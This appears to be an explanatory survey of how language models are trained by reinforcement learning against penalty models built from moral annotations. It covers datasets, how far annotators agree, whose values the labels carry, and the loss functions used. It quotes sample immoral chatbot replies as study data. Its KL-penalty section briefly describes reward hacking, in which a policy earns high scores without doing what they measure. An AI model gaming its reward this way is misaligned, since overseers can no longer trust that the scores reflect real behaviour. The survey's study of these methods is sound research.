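# Using reinforcement learning with penalty models to make language models produce less immoral text

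## What it means to penalise a language model for immoral text

Language models trained to answer people sometimes produce replies that people find immoral, such as ones that encourage cruelty or make light of a crime. To reduce such replies, developers can collect people's moral judgments and use them to train a second model, the penalty model, to score how immoral those people would find a text. They then train the language model by reinforcement learning, in which it receives a reward for each reply it produces. They subtract the penalty score from that reward, and over many rounds the language model produces the penalised kind of reply less often.

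In this work, a text counts as immoral if particular annotators, or a scorer trained on their judgments, rated it as wrong. The earliest scorer in this line of work learned from *Goofus & Gallant*, a children's comic strip in which Goofus always misbehaves and Gallant always behaves well by the Western standards of the time. A scorer trained on other people's judgments would penalise different things.

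### Why a language model produces immoral replies at all

A language model works through a text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. Peng, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning a Transformer-Based Language Model to Avoid Generating Non-Normative Text*, describe the procedure: given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and sampling from that distribution yields the next piece of text. The probability of a whole reply y to a prompt x is the product of these steps:

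π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The letter π stands for "policy", the reinforcement learning term for the language model treated as a probability distribution over replies. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Replies are sampled by chance, so the same prompt can produce a kind reply one time and a vicious one the next. A developer can therefore measure and change how often vicious replies occur.

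A language model is first trained to predict text. It processes a very large body of text, and training raises the probability of whichever token actually came next, whether the sentence is decent or cruel. The final version of *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models* (Peng et al., 2020) points out that web pages mix the speech of many groups with different norms, including people who are trolling, and that stories have antagonists (and heroes who kill them). A model that reproduces the statistics of this material will sometimes generate racist abuse and descriptions of murder and other crimes.

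*Second Thoughts are Best* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, assigned more probability to an immoral continuation of a situation than to a moral one. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and later models tell right from wrong far better. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) tested four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters that had been trained only on prediction. Using an algorithm that searches for mutually consistent labels, and no human labels, they got verdicts on everyday moral claims that matched people's at least 81% of the time. But a model that can recognise what people condemn may still produce it, because predicting a novel well means predicting the murderer's lines as well as the victim's.

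Reinforcement learning trains a language model on replies that the model itself produces. It needs only a numerical score for each reply, not a text to imitate as prediction does. The procedure samples a reply, obtains its score and changes the model's weights to make high-scoring replies more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. Training rules that do this directly from the scores are called policy gradient methods. They treat the scorer as a black box, so it can evaluate a whole reply before returning a score. This matters for moral judgments because they seldom depend on a single word.

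### One exchange, from annotation to update

Ziems, Yu and colleagues (2022) built *The Moral Integrity Corpus* by collecting questions from Reddit, having chatbots answer them and paying people to judge the morality of the answers. One chatbot, asked whether all life is of equal value, replied that it would enjoy seeing its own dog kill the user's dog in a fight.

The pipeline begins with a moral annotation of this exchange. In the corpus, annotators write a rule of thumb, a one-sentence moral judgment about an action, and mark whether the reply agrees with it, among other attributes. For example, the corpus gives the rule "It is bad to use harmful substances" for a chatbot that said it smoked marijuana. For the exchange about the dog, an annotator might write that it is wrong to take pleasure in an animal's death and mark the reply as breaking that rule.

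Thousands of such annotations then serve as training data for the penalty model, which takes a prompt with a reply and outputs a number. On a scale from 0 to 1, for example, the dog reply might score 0.9. A model does the scoring instead of people because reinforcement learning constantly samples new replies that no annotator has seen, and there are too many to score by hand.

The penalty alone would be a poor guide, because a chatbot that answered every question with "I don't know" would never incur it. So developers combine it with a score for usefulness, which commonly comes from a reward model, a network trained to approximate people's preferences between replies. In its simplest form the combined reward is

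R(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · c(x, y)

where r is the usefulness score, c the penalty and λ the penalty weight, which sets how much a moral fault counts against usefulness. With invented numbers, let λ be 2 and let the dog reply score 0.2 for usefulness. Its reward is 0.2 − 1.8 = −1.6. Let the model also sample a second reply to the same question, that all life matters but a person comes before an insect, with a usefulness of 0.7 and a penalty of 0.05. That one earns 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6.

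The algorithm compares each reply's reward with a baseline, here the average of the two rewards, −0.5. This gives the dog reply an advantage of −1.1 and the other reply an advantage of +1.1. The update then changes the weights slightly, making the tokens of the dog reply less probable after this prompt and those of the other reply more probable. Two policy-gradient algorithms recur in this literature. GRPO calculates its baseline from a group of replies, as here, while PPO usually has a separate network estimate it. Since the same weights produce all replies, developers hope that the change carries over to replies about cats and to questions that nobody annotated.

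Most set-ups also include a KL penalty, which penalises the policy for moving its probabilities away from those of the reference model, a frozen copy from before training. This penalty does not depend on whether the text is moral. In *Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation*, Dognin, Rios and colleagues (2024) give the usual reason for including it, which is to guard against reward hacking, where a policy gets high scores without doing what the scores were meant to measure.

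Some designs combine usefulness and morality into a single number, which can be positive or negative. In *Can Reinforcement Learning Be Used With Language Models For Normative Value Alignment?*, an undated student project at Stanford, Shin gives the example of a chatbot that recommends joining a criminal organisation and living violently. That reply receives a reward of −4.0 for a user who cares strongly about harm.

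A penalty can make immoral text less likely but can't rule it out, because the last step of a language model's computation gives every token a probability above zero. If training cuts a reply's frequency from one in 100 samples to one in 10,000, the reply will still appear about 100 times in a million samples.

### Filtering, blocking and steering

Developers have other means of keeping immoral text from users, and the penalty is easy to confuse with them.

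Developers can filter the training data so that the model learns from cleaner text. Like a penalty during training, this shapes the model's weights, but it acts only on the texts that go in, and a model can produce immoral replies after learning from harmless text. Ziems and colleagues describe a chatbot that, asked about its latest romantic interest, answers that it has discovered how much it loves its sister. This reply is wrong only as an answer to that question, so a filter that checked it alone would let it through. To detect the problem, a scorer has to read the question and the reply together.

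Blocking does not change the model's weights. A classifier or a list of banned words checks each finished reply, or each word, and stops what it catches. Word lists are crude because, as Shin notes, a list containing "Jewish" or "Muslim" blocks discussion of the groups it should protect. A good classifier avoids this problem and could in principle also serve as a penalty model. A penalty model runs during training and can then be switched off, whereas a blocking classifier has to run on every conversation because the underlying model still produces immoral replies at the old rate. However, blocking stops every reply it recognises as immoral from reaching the user, which a penalty cannot do. The two methods can easily be used together.

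A developer can also steer the choice of words during generation, again without lasting change to the weights. Plug and Play Language Models, a method from 2019, uses a classifier to nudge each word as the model produces it. Peng and colleagues object that a sentence's moral meaning may not be clear until its end, as when someone quotes an insult to condemn it. A more sophisticated method, described in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), combines several language models and reward models at generation time. A developer can adjust how much each one counts without retraining any of them, but the method needs extra computation for every reply.

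Further training on good examples is the method closest to the penalty, and it also changes the model's weights. It needs a large collection of exemplary text, and Peng and colleagues turned to reinforcement learning partly because no very large one existed. Imitation also provides no direct signal about the bad replies a model is already likely to produce.

Liu and colleagues used GPT-2 to compare some of these alternatives on questions from the Moral Integrity Corpus. Crowd workers rated how much each method improved on an immoral reply, on a scale from 1 to 7. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 2.88, data filtering 2.51, and safe beam search, which restricts word choice during generation, 2.90. The test was hard because the model had to continue text that already contained the immoral reply, so the scores reflect recovery from a bad start more than behaviour in everyday conversation.

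### From punishing GPT-2 to rewarding moral reasoning

The method grew out of work on human preferences. In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues had people choose between continuations of a text, trained a reward model on about 5,000 of these choices, and used it to fine-tune GPT-2 to write what people preferred, mainly text with a positive tone. Peng and colleagues saw that cheerful text can still break social norms. In January 2020 they replaced the reward model with the classifier trained on *Goofus & Gallant* and added a penalty to GPT-2's training loss whenever it produced a sentence the classifier labelled norm-breaking. This roughly halved the share of such sentences in their science-fiction test.

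An earlier classifier rated sentences from stories, but Ziems and colleagues wanted judgments of conversation. In 2022 they argued that both classifiers and reinforcement learning lacked reliable human judgments to learn from, and they built a corpus to supply them. The term "penalty models" comes from their plans for future work, which included training such models with policy-gradient reinforcement learning for "demoting immoral generations".

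Few people carried out the plan as written. Dognin and colleagues at IBM came closest. They trained a classifier for each of five moral values, such as care and loyalty, then used PPO to train a 12-billion-parameter chatbot against each classifier in turn, with questions from the corpus. Their score measures the probability that a reply is acceptable, so it is the opposite of the penalty. Shin's project also used the corpus, with rewards fitted to individual users' moral outlooks.

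By then the larger developers were using a different approach. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), part of Anthropic's work towards a "helpful, honest, and harmless" assistant, found that models trained to rank replies did much better than models trained to imitate good ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback builds on such rankings. An annotator who prefers the harmless reply of two in effect penalises the other, without writing down a moral rule or even calling it immoral. In 2022, Constitutional AI used a language model that followed written principles to make many of these choices. In *Training Ethical Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, Duarte-Vasquez, Thapa and colleagues (2026) count this step among the precursors of their own work. The moral penalty thus largely became part of a general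 preference score. Safe RLHF, an algorithm from 2024, is an exception because it treats safety as a separate constraint.

Recent work uses explicit moral scores again, now mostly as rewards. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) use GRPO to train a model on 680 dilemmas that people disagree about, rewarding it for choosing the action that a given ethical theory favours and for reasoning according to that theory. In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, Singh (2026) trains models to play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player has an incentive to betray the other. The reward is the game's payoff plus half of a moral score for either the move or the reasoning behind it. This is the combined reward described above, except that the moral term is added instead of subtracted.

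Rewarding a model for arguing well about moral questions can fail to make it judge them better. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) had a model argue dilemmas from classic novels and judge its own arguments, with higher rewards for the better ones. After training, swapping the order of the options in a hard dilemma changed the model's verdict in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3%. But its accuracy at identifying the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, and it sided with whoever was telling the story about as often as before.

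## The moral annotations: what people label and how far they agree

What a penalty model learns depends on the question its annotators answered. Some annotators mark a sentence as right or wrong. Others write down the rule a reply breaks, grade how bad an act is, or pick the less harmful of two replies. These labels give different information about what was wrong and how many people would agree.

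### The main kinds of label

The simplest label is a yes or no for one sentence, and the comic strip *Goofus & Gallant* provides such labels without annotators. In *Learning Norms from Stories*, Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) took 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017, replaced the boys' names with pronouns, and labelled each sentence norm-breaking or acceptable according to which boy it described. Twenty people who labelled such sentences without knowing the character matched the comic 81.8% of the time. Some sentences don't suit a yes or no, however. In an example from *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues, 2025), a boy tells his father that he has probably broken his camera and apologises, so one label has to cover both the damage and the apology.

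*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) presents ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples about justice, duties, virtues, well-being and commonsense morality. For the commonsense part, crowd workers wrote short first-person scenarios in which the narrator either does something clearly wrong or does not. "I broke into a building" counts as wrong, although a firefighter might have a good reason to do it. For well-being, workers ranked scenarios by how pleasant they would be. For example, biting into a sour apple ranks above eating a laundry detergent pod.

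A rule of thumb also records why something is wrong. For *Social Chemistry 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) showed workers 104,000 everyday situations and asked for one to five rules about each, worded as if for a five-year-old. They collected 292,000 rules, averaging ten words each. Further labels describe each rule, including how many people would agree with it and whether any law applies. The Moral Integrity Corpus applies this format to chatbots' replies.

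Other annotators grade how bad an act is. For *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021), a group of students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code from 25 text adventure games and marking every morally significant event. Each annotation records whether the act is good or bad, whether it affects the player's character or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3. Murder gets a 3 and theft a 2. A failed attempt scores one point less, with a minimum of 1, so attempted theft gets a 1 and attempted murder would get a 2, the same as a completed theft. The researchers measure a program's immorality by adding up the degrees of its bad acts towards others, so two thefts count as worse than one murder. This may not matter much for comparing game-playing programs, but a penalty built on the same sum would train a policy to prefer one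 murder to two thefts.

The larger safety datasets use paired choices. For *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) collected replies to provocative questions from a small chatbot, Alpaca-7B. Annotators first checked each question and reply together against 14 categories of harm, such as animal abuse, privacy violation and "non-violent unethical behavior". An exchange counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any category. Annotators then ranked several replies to the same question, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A full recipe for methamphetamine would rank high for helpfulness and very low for harmlessness. Each ranking is split into pairs, so six replies give 15 comparisons. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) used the same scheme in *Safe RLHF*. The categories go beyond immorality (one is "controversial topics, politics"), so a penalty trained on these labels may also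 discourage replies that few people would call wrong.

### Building the Moral Integrity Corpus

Ziems and colleagues started with nearly five million questions from AskReddit, a forum for open-ended questions. They kept a question if it and its top answer each contained a strongly subjective word and a word from a dictionary of moral terms. This left 217,700 questions. Three chatbots of the time (BlenderBot, DialoGPT and GPT-Neo) answered each one, giving 653,100 prompt-reply pairs. The researchers then dropped replies without a moral term and used a classifier to remove those that made no sense or had no moral content. About 93,500 pairs remained, and annotators labeled a random 38,000 of them. The word filter can exclude callous replies written in neutral language.

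Three annotators independently wrote one rule of thumb each for every pair. This produced 114,000 annotations with 99,000 distinct rules. A rule had to make sense to someone who had not read the conversation. In an example from the instructions, a chatbot says it would laugh if a kidnapper made it choose which parent to kill. "It is wrong to laugh at your parents' death" is an acceptable rule, while "It is wrong to be insensitive" is too vague.

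The annotator then answered four questions about the rule:

- Does the reply agree with the rule, disagree with it, or neither?
- What share of people worldwide would accept the rule? The five options run from under 1% to over 99%.
- How serious is it to break the rule, from 1 ("fine") through 3 ("bad") to 5 ("worst")?
- Which moral foundations does the rule rest on? This term comes from a theory in social psychology that sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

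For example, one chatbot said it would kill the love of its life for a million dollars. The annotator wrote the rule "It is wrong to kill your significant other" and marked the reply as disagreeing with it. They gave the rule the highest severity and a consensus above 99%, and classed it under care and loyalty. Each annotator also wrote a better reply, which a developer could use as an example for a model to imitate.

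### From four rules to one penalty

Most replies are harder to score than that one. In the marijuana example, someone asks a chatbot whether it ever smokes the drug illegally. It says that it does so to relax and that this helps its anxiety. Ziems and colleagues list four relevant rules, and the reply breaks two of them and fits the other two. The table adds invented values for consensus and severity.

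| Rule of thumb | The reply | Share of people who accept the rule | Severity of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is bad to use harmful substances | breaks it | 0.8 | 2 |
| Breaking the law is wrong | breaks it | 0.8 | 2 |
| It's okay to try recreational drugs | fits it | 0.15 | 1 |
| You should be able to use any kind of medical treatment that works | fits it | 0.5 | 4 |

One simple way to get a penalty between 0 and 1 is to give each rule a weight w and divide the weight of the broken rules by the weight of all the rules:

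c = (sum of w over broken rules) / (sum of w over all rules)

If every rule counts equally, the penalty is 2/4 = 0.5. Weighting by consensus raises it to 1.6/2.25 = 0.71, because more people accept the rules against drugs and lawbreaking. Weighting by severity lowers it to 4/9 = 0.44, because denying someone a treatment that works is the most serious breach in the table. Weighting by the product of consensus and severity gives 3.2/5.35 = 0.60.

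Cut-offs change the result even more. The same annotations give this reply a penalty of 1 if a developer counts only rules that at least three-quarters of people accept, but 0 if the developer counts only rules with a severity of 4 or more. With a penalty weight of 2, as in the earlier example of a combined reward, switching from severity weights to consensus weights lowers this reply's reward by a further 0.53.

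The formula also lets a reply offset a broken rule by fitting others, so a cruel reply could lower its penalty by also praising honesty. Counting only the broken rules would prevent this. But almost any reply to a contested question breaks a rule that someone holds, so the policy might then learn to avoid those questions.

### How far the annotators agree

To check the labels, Ziems and colleagues had three new annotators relabel each rule's attributes without seeing its conversation. Agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation, ranged from 0.42 to 0.72 across the attributes, which the authors call fair to moderate. The intraclass correlation is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the rules rather than between the raters.

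Consensus and severity, which moved the penalty so much in the marijuana example, are among the less reliable labels. A person's ratings correlated with the recorded labels at 0.30 for severity and 0.17 for consensus. People did much better at judging whether a reply agrees with a rule, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs up to 100) of 82.9. A developer who weights rules by consensus therefore depends heavily on one of the least reliable labels in the corpus.

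Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, found even less agreement on a nearly identical question. They examined 400 rules from *Social Chemistry 101*. For each rule, 50 Americans had estimated how many people would agree with it. The annotators' Krippendorff's alpha was −0.032, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Alpha can be low when most answers fall into one or two bands, so the figure may understate how much the annotators agreed. Still, one person's estimate looks like poor evidence of what most people believe, and most of the 292,000 rules were labeled by only one person.

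For paired choices, agreement seems to depend on how the question is worded. In the Safe RLHF experiment, annotators who gave one overall preference agreed 61.65% of the time. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. This is probably because annotators answering a single question must decide for themselves how much harm to accept in a useful answer. Dai and colleagues also had researchers inspect a tenth of the labels, and these researchers approved at least 90% of the separate judgments but under 80% of the combined ones.

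Two people flipping coins would agree half the time, so these percentages show less agreement than they appear to. Agreement on the combined question was about 23% of the way from chance to full agreement, compared with 38% for helpfulness and 33% for safety. Splitting the question may not reliably raise agreement. In BeaverTails, where annotators also judged the two qualities separately, agreement was 62.39% on helpfulness and 60.91% on harmlessness, about the same as for the combined question in Safe RLHF. The two projects used different replies, so the comparison is rough.

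Agreement was much higher for the plain safe-or-unsafe label in BeaverTails, at 81.68%, where random labelling at the same rates would give about 51%. Annotators find it easier to recognise a harmful reply than to say which of two replies is worse, particularly when both are harmful or neither is.

Agreement is high in other datasets partly because researchers excluded contested examples. For ETHICS, Hendrycks and colleagues discarded scenarios with low agreement, avoided topics such as mercy killing, and kept Reddit posts only if at least 95% of voters gave the same verdict. Frazier and colleagues collected five labels for each of 800 sentences from science-fiction plots and kept only the 445 sentences whose labels were unanimous. This filtering produces clean training data, but during reinforcement learning the policy also produces replies on the excluded subjects, and the penalty model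 has to score them.

### Whose morality the labels carry

The 186 people who annotated the Moral Integrity Corpus all lived in the United States. The quarter who described themselves as conservative-leaning wrote 22% of the annotations. On a questionnaire, liberal annotators put more weight on care and fairness than on loyalty, authority and sanctity, while conservative annotators valued all five more evenly. Annotators choose which rule to write, so a mostly liberal group will probably write more rules about harm and fewer about duty or purity. They also had to answer at least six of seven test questions correctly, most of them about moral foundations. One question asked which foundation "Lying is wrong" belongs to, and the correct answer was loyalty. Annotators may therefore agree partly because they learned the same theory.

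The other datasets also have limits. The annotators of ETHICS were English speakers from the United States, Canada and Britain. Annotators in India agreed with 93.9% of the commonsense labels, but only after the researchers had removed the divisive subjects. The more than 70 people who annotated BeaverTails all had at least a college-level education.

The main objection would remain even with a wider pool of annotators. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) raise it in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, a response to Delphi, which is a model trained to give moral verdicts on everyday situations (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021). Delphi's makers presented it as descriptive ethics, an account of what people think. Talat and colleagues reply that a moral verdict is a claim about how someone ought to act, so a system that gives verdicts on whatever users type in is prescriptive,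 whatever its makers intended.

They also reject averaging people's judgments to find the right moral answer. The average of many guesses at an ox's weight can be close to the truth because the ox has a weight to measure, but moral questions have no such measurement. The average often just reproduces the majority's view, and they give the example of prejudice against Roma people, which most of the population holds in parts of Europe. Moral views also change through argument, as they did over slavery, but a trained model gives people no way to contest its verdicts. Nobody is clearly accountable for those verdicts either, because the model recombines the workers' judgments into new ones that no worker made.

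Ziems and colleagues answer that their corpus is descriptive in a way that Delphi is not. They do not treat its rules as binding on everyone, and one reply can have several conflicting rules, along with estimates of how widely people accept them. The corpus is meant to reveal the moral assumptions that chatbots already make. Domain experts would handle any moderation later.

This defence is convincing for the corpus, but it fails once the labels become a training penalty, which the same paper proposes. The statement "an American annotator thought this reply broke a rule against drug use" is true whether or not drug use is wrong. To compute a penalty, however, a developer has to decide which rules count and by how much, and the update then makes the reply less likely for every user. No expert reviews the score before it is used to change the weights, and the score alone doesn't show that half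 the annotators saw nothing wrong.

In one of the corpus's examples, a user whose mother has terminal cancer says she wishes she could move somewhere that allows assisted suicide. The chatbot replies that this is a personal decision. An annotator wrote the rule that people should have the right to end their own lives, marked the reply as agreeing with it, and guessed that 5% to 25% of people worldwide would accept it. Suppose another annotator adds an opposing rule with a consensus of 0.8. Weighting by consensus gives the reply a penalty of 0.8/(0.8 + 0.15) = 0.84. Training would then teach the policy to stop expressing a minority view on the basis of two Americans' guesses about world opinion.

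Omitting the penalty isn't neutral either, because a language model trained on web text already favours some moral views that nobody deliberately chose. A penalty built from separate rules at least makes the choices explicit, so others can inspect the rules' weights, object to them and retrain the model with different ones. Talat and colleagues' objection is also weaker against a penalty for murder for money than against one for the reply about assisted suicide. In both cases the developer is still prescribing moral views and should acknowledge it.

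### Keeping disagreement in the data

The first step is to keep each annotator's answer, because dissent can't be recovered from a dataset that stores only the majority label. The Moral Integrity Corpus does this and also records the workers' politics and moral foundations, so a developer can train separate penalty models for different outlooks and see where their scores differ. BeaverTails has an average of 3.34 annotations for each exchange, and its annotators rated how certain they were. A penalty model could learn the proportion of annotators who called a reply unsafe, so that a reply flagged by one of three annotators would get a lower penalty than one flagged by all three. With so few votes per reply, that proportion is only a rough estimate.

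Researchers can also collect disputed cases on purpose. Alongside the clear scenarios in ETHICS, Hendrycks and colleagues assembled about 1,000 that had divided Reddit users. They wanted a model to recognise such cases, but the models of 2020 were poor at it. A penalty model that could recognise them might apply no penalty when people disagree, so that the reward depends only on the usefulness score.

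By contrast, the annotators of the Jiminy Cricket games marked an act if any one of several ethical traditions considered it morally significant. This protects minority concerns about harm, such as the suffering of animals, but a penalty based on it would apply to far more text. By this standard the marijuana reply is wrong, since someone's rule forbids it. A developer who wants to respect disagreement has to choose between penalising whatever anyone objects to and penalising only what nearly everyone objects to.

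### Labels written by models

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, and they are hard to learn from when people disagree. Al Nahian and colleagues faced these problems when they asked crowd workers which of 27 social principles each *Goofus & Gallant* panel upholds or violates. Agreement was 0.54 on Fleiss' kappa, another scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, choose two principles per panel and asked people to check a sample. The checkers accepted at least one of the two principles in 93% of cases and both in 61%. Accepting a plausible suggestion takes much less agreement than picking the same principle from a list of 27, so people may have disagreed as much as before even though the labels became more consistent.

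Duarte-Vasquez and colleagues had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro compare written justifications for moral choices, one ethical theory at a time, and mark the better one. Gemini had written some of the justifications itself. For virtue ethics and justice, the justifications it rejected were more detailed than those it chose, although the reasoning was about equally good. Policies trained on these preferences fell back to roughly their original accuracy. The human labels in ETHICS were also flawed, because the order of the two scenarios in the utilitarian comparisons tended to reveal the answer.

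Alizadeh and colleagues tested a search for mutually consistent labels that uses no judge. It starts from a few random labels and keeps revising them, favouring sets in which the model can predict each label from the rest and no two labels contradict each other. On the commonsense scenarios in ETHICS, the resulting labels matched the human ones 86% of the time for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 96% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. On utilitarian comparisons, both reached only 60%. ETHICS has been public since 2020, so the models may have seen some of it in training.

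The researchers also checked these labels for prejudice, using statements asserting that each of 213 groups of people has each of 38 human rights. The consistent labels were wrong in 4.1% of cases, compared with 9.85% for the chatbot versions of the same models. The improvement was smallest for religion, sexual orientation and gender identity.

Model-written labels may also narrow the range of moral views. When Galarnyk and colleagues gave their 400 rules to 11 language models from 2024 or earlier, the models agreed with one another more than the human annotators did, with an alpha of 0.11 to 0.16. All 11 models gave answers closest to those of people under 40. Eight were closest to people earning $75,000 to $100,000 a year, and the other three to people earning less than $30,000. The consistency search would probably narrow the range further, because it looks for one coherent set of verdicts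 and treats a contradiction as an error, even when it reflects a real difference between people.

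## The penalty model: from labels to a score

A penalty model usually starts as a language model, because a network that has learned to predict text already captures much of what a reply means. Developers add a small output layer that turns the network's internal state into a single number, then train the model on moral annotations. The safety scorer in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), for example, is an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chatbot with such a layer.

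The meaning of the score depends on the loss, a formula that measures how far the penalty model's output is from the annotation. Training adjusts the weights to make the loss smaller. Yes-or-no labels, severity grades and paired choices each need a different loss.

### Classifying and grading

For yes-or-no labels, the model outputs a probability p that annotators would call the reply immoral. Let t be 1 if they did call it immoral and 0 if they did not. The usual loss is the cross-entropy:

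L = −t · log p − (1 − t) · log(1 − p)

If the penalty model outputs p = 0.9, the loss is 0.11 when the annotators called the reply immoral and 2.30 when they called it acceptable. Confident mistakes increase the loss so much that the average loss over similar replies is smallest when p matches the share of them that annotators called immoral.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a safety scorer of this type. DeepSeek trained it on 106,000 prompts, each with a reply marked safe or unsafe under written guidelines. Peng and colleagues used only their classifier's final output, 0 or 1, so a sentence that barely counts as norm-breaking gets the same value as a sentence about a murder.

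Regression is suited to severity grades because the model predicts the grade itself. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted grade and the annotator's. Ziems and colleagues trained two small language models, BERT and ALBERT, this way on the Moral Integrity Corpus. The average grade minimizes this loss, so if three people rate similar breaches 2, 2 and 5, the best prediction is 3, which none of them gave. The loss also treats the step from "fine" to "unwise" as equal to the step from "horrible" to "worst", which the annotators may not have meant.

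The severity model in this corpus rates a rule of thumb without using the conversation, so it cannot score a reply by itself. A developer would also need a model that writes a rule for each new reply and another that checks whether the reply breaks it. Ziems and colleagues built both, but their best rule-writing model produced an irrelevant rule nearly 28% of the time, and that error carries into the later steps. Training one model to predict severity directly from the prompt and reply would be simpler, but the penalty would come without a rule to explain it.

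### Paired choices and the missing zero

When annotators compare two replies to the same prompt, their labels give an order but no amounts. The standard way to turn such orders into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If c is the score, the probability that people find reply y₁ more harmful than reply y₂ is

P(y₁ worse than y₂) = σ(c(y₁) − c(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

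The function σ turns any number into a probability. A score difference of 0 gives 0.5, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. If annotators found y₁ worse, the loss is −log σ(c(y₁) − c(y₂)), so training raises y₁'s score relative to y₂'s. The scorer in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* learned from pairs like these, which experts had checked for safety violations.

This loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both leaves it unchanged. Because annotators never compare replies to different prompts, the scores for one prompt can all be much higher than those for another. These offsets don't affect how replies to the same prompt rank. A constant also wouldn't matter in the simple reward r − λc, because the algorithm compares each reply with the average for its prompt and the constant cancels out.

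A penalty often needs a threshold score above which a reply counts as harmful, and rankings alone don't provide one. If a user asks how to prune roses and the policy produces two harmless replies, a scorer trained only on rankings still gives one of them a higher penalty, and the scores don't show that neither deserves any. If the replies are two recipes for a poison, the less complete one gets the lower penalty, although both are harmful. A developer needs a threshold to penalise only harmful replies, or to raise the penalty weight for as long as the average reply is harmful, as Dai and colleagues do in Safe RLHF.

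Dai and colleagues fix that point with an imaginary reply, y₀, which lies exactly on the border between safe and unsafe. They set c(y₀) = 0. A harmful reply is worse than the borderline one, and the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability of that comparison:

P(y worse than y₀) = σ(c(y) − c(y₀)) = σ(c(y))

For a harmless reply the comparison goes the other way:

P(y₀ worse than y) = σ(c(y₀) − c(y)) = σ(−c(y))

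Let s be +1 if annotators marked the reply harmful and −1 if they marked it harmless. The probability in either case is then σ(s · c(y)). Nobody has to write y₀, because the formula uses only its score, which is zero.

Each annotated pair now supplies three comparisons, one between the two replies and one between each reply and y₀. Adding up their negative logarithms gives the loss of the cost model, which is Dai and colleagues' name for the penalty model:

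L = −log σ(c(y₁) − c(y₂)) − log σ(s₁ · c(y₁)) − log σ(s₂ · c(y₂))

Suppose annotators marked both replies harmful and found y₁ worse, and the model scores them 1.5 and −0.5. The order is right, so the ranking term is only 0.13. But y₂ has a negative score despite being marked harmful, and the other two terms are 0.20 and 0.97, for a total of 1.30. Raising both scores by 1 leaves the ranking term at 0.13 and cuts the total to 0.68. Training therefore raises both scores, which the ranking term alone would not do because it depends only on the difference between them.

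The last two terms are the cross-entropy loss again, with σ(c(y)) as the probability that a reply is harmful, so the cost model both classifies and ranks replies. To test whether the ranking helped, Dai and colleagues also trained a policy against a plain safety classifier. GPT-4 judged that this policy's harmlessness improved much less than with the cost model. This is probably because training a classifier does little to separate the scores of a bad reply and a worse one once both are well past the decision boundary, so the scores give the policy less direction when all its replies are harmful.

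### A model judge with written criteria

A developer can also skip the training and prompt a general-purpose language model to check each reply against written criteria, such as "The reply does not encourage cruelty". The penalty can be the share of criteria that the reply breaks. To change the scorer, the developer rewrites the criteria instead of collecting new annotations. However, the verdicts can depend on irrelevant details. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) lists sensitivity to the order of the options and the phrasing of the prompt among the known faults of model judges.

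Guard models combine the two approaches. They are language models trained to answer "safe" or "unsafe" about an exchange. *ThinkSafe* (2026) describes how to get a graded score from one by using the probabilities of the two words instead of the word it outputs. Written as a penalty, the formula is

c(x, y) = P(unsafe) / (P(safe) + P(unsafe))

If the guard model gives "safe" a probability of 0.6 and "unsafe" 0.2, the penalty is 0.2/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.25. If the penalty were based only on the model's output word, "safe", it would be 0.

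### How often the scorers are right

A penalty depends most on judging whether a reply agrees with a rule. On the Moral Integrity Corpus, the best classifiers reached an F1 score of 76.0 on this task, while people reached 82.9.

The models predicted severity better than people did. ALBERT's predictions correlated with the recorded labels at 0.59, about twice the correlation for one person. This does not make the model a better moral judge, because the test measures how well it predicts the average habits of all the annotators. The model learns those habits from thousands of labels, whereas one person's ratings reflect that person's own habits.

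A scorer also has to work on text that the policy produces, which may differ from the text the scorer learned from. Peng and colleagues tested this by having GPT-2 continue sentences from five collections and crowd workers label the results. The collections include Plotto, a catalogue of plots for fiction writers, and ROCstories, a set of short stories about everyday life. The last two classifiers in the table detect toxic language and negative sentiment rather than broken norms.

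| Collection | Accuracy on the original text | Accuracy on GPT-2's text |
|---|---|---|
| Plotto | 89.7% | 81.3% |
| Science-fiction plots | 87.5% | 82.1% |
| ROCstories | 94.6% | 90.6% |
| Toxic comments | 94.3% | 86.8% |
| Reviews (sentiment) | 93.9% | 88.1% |

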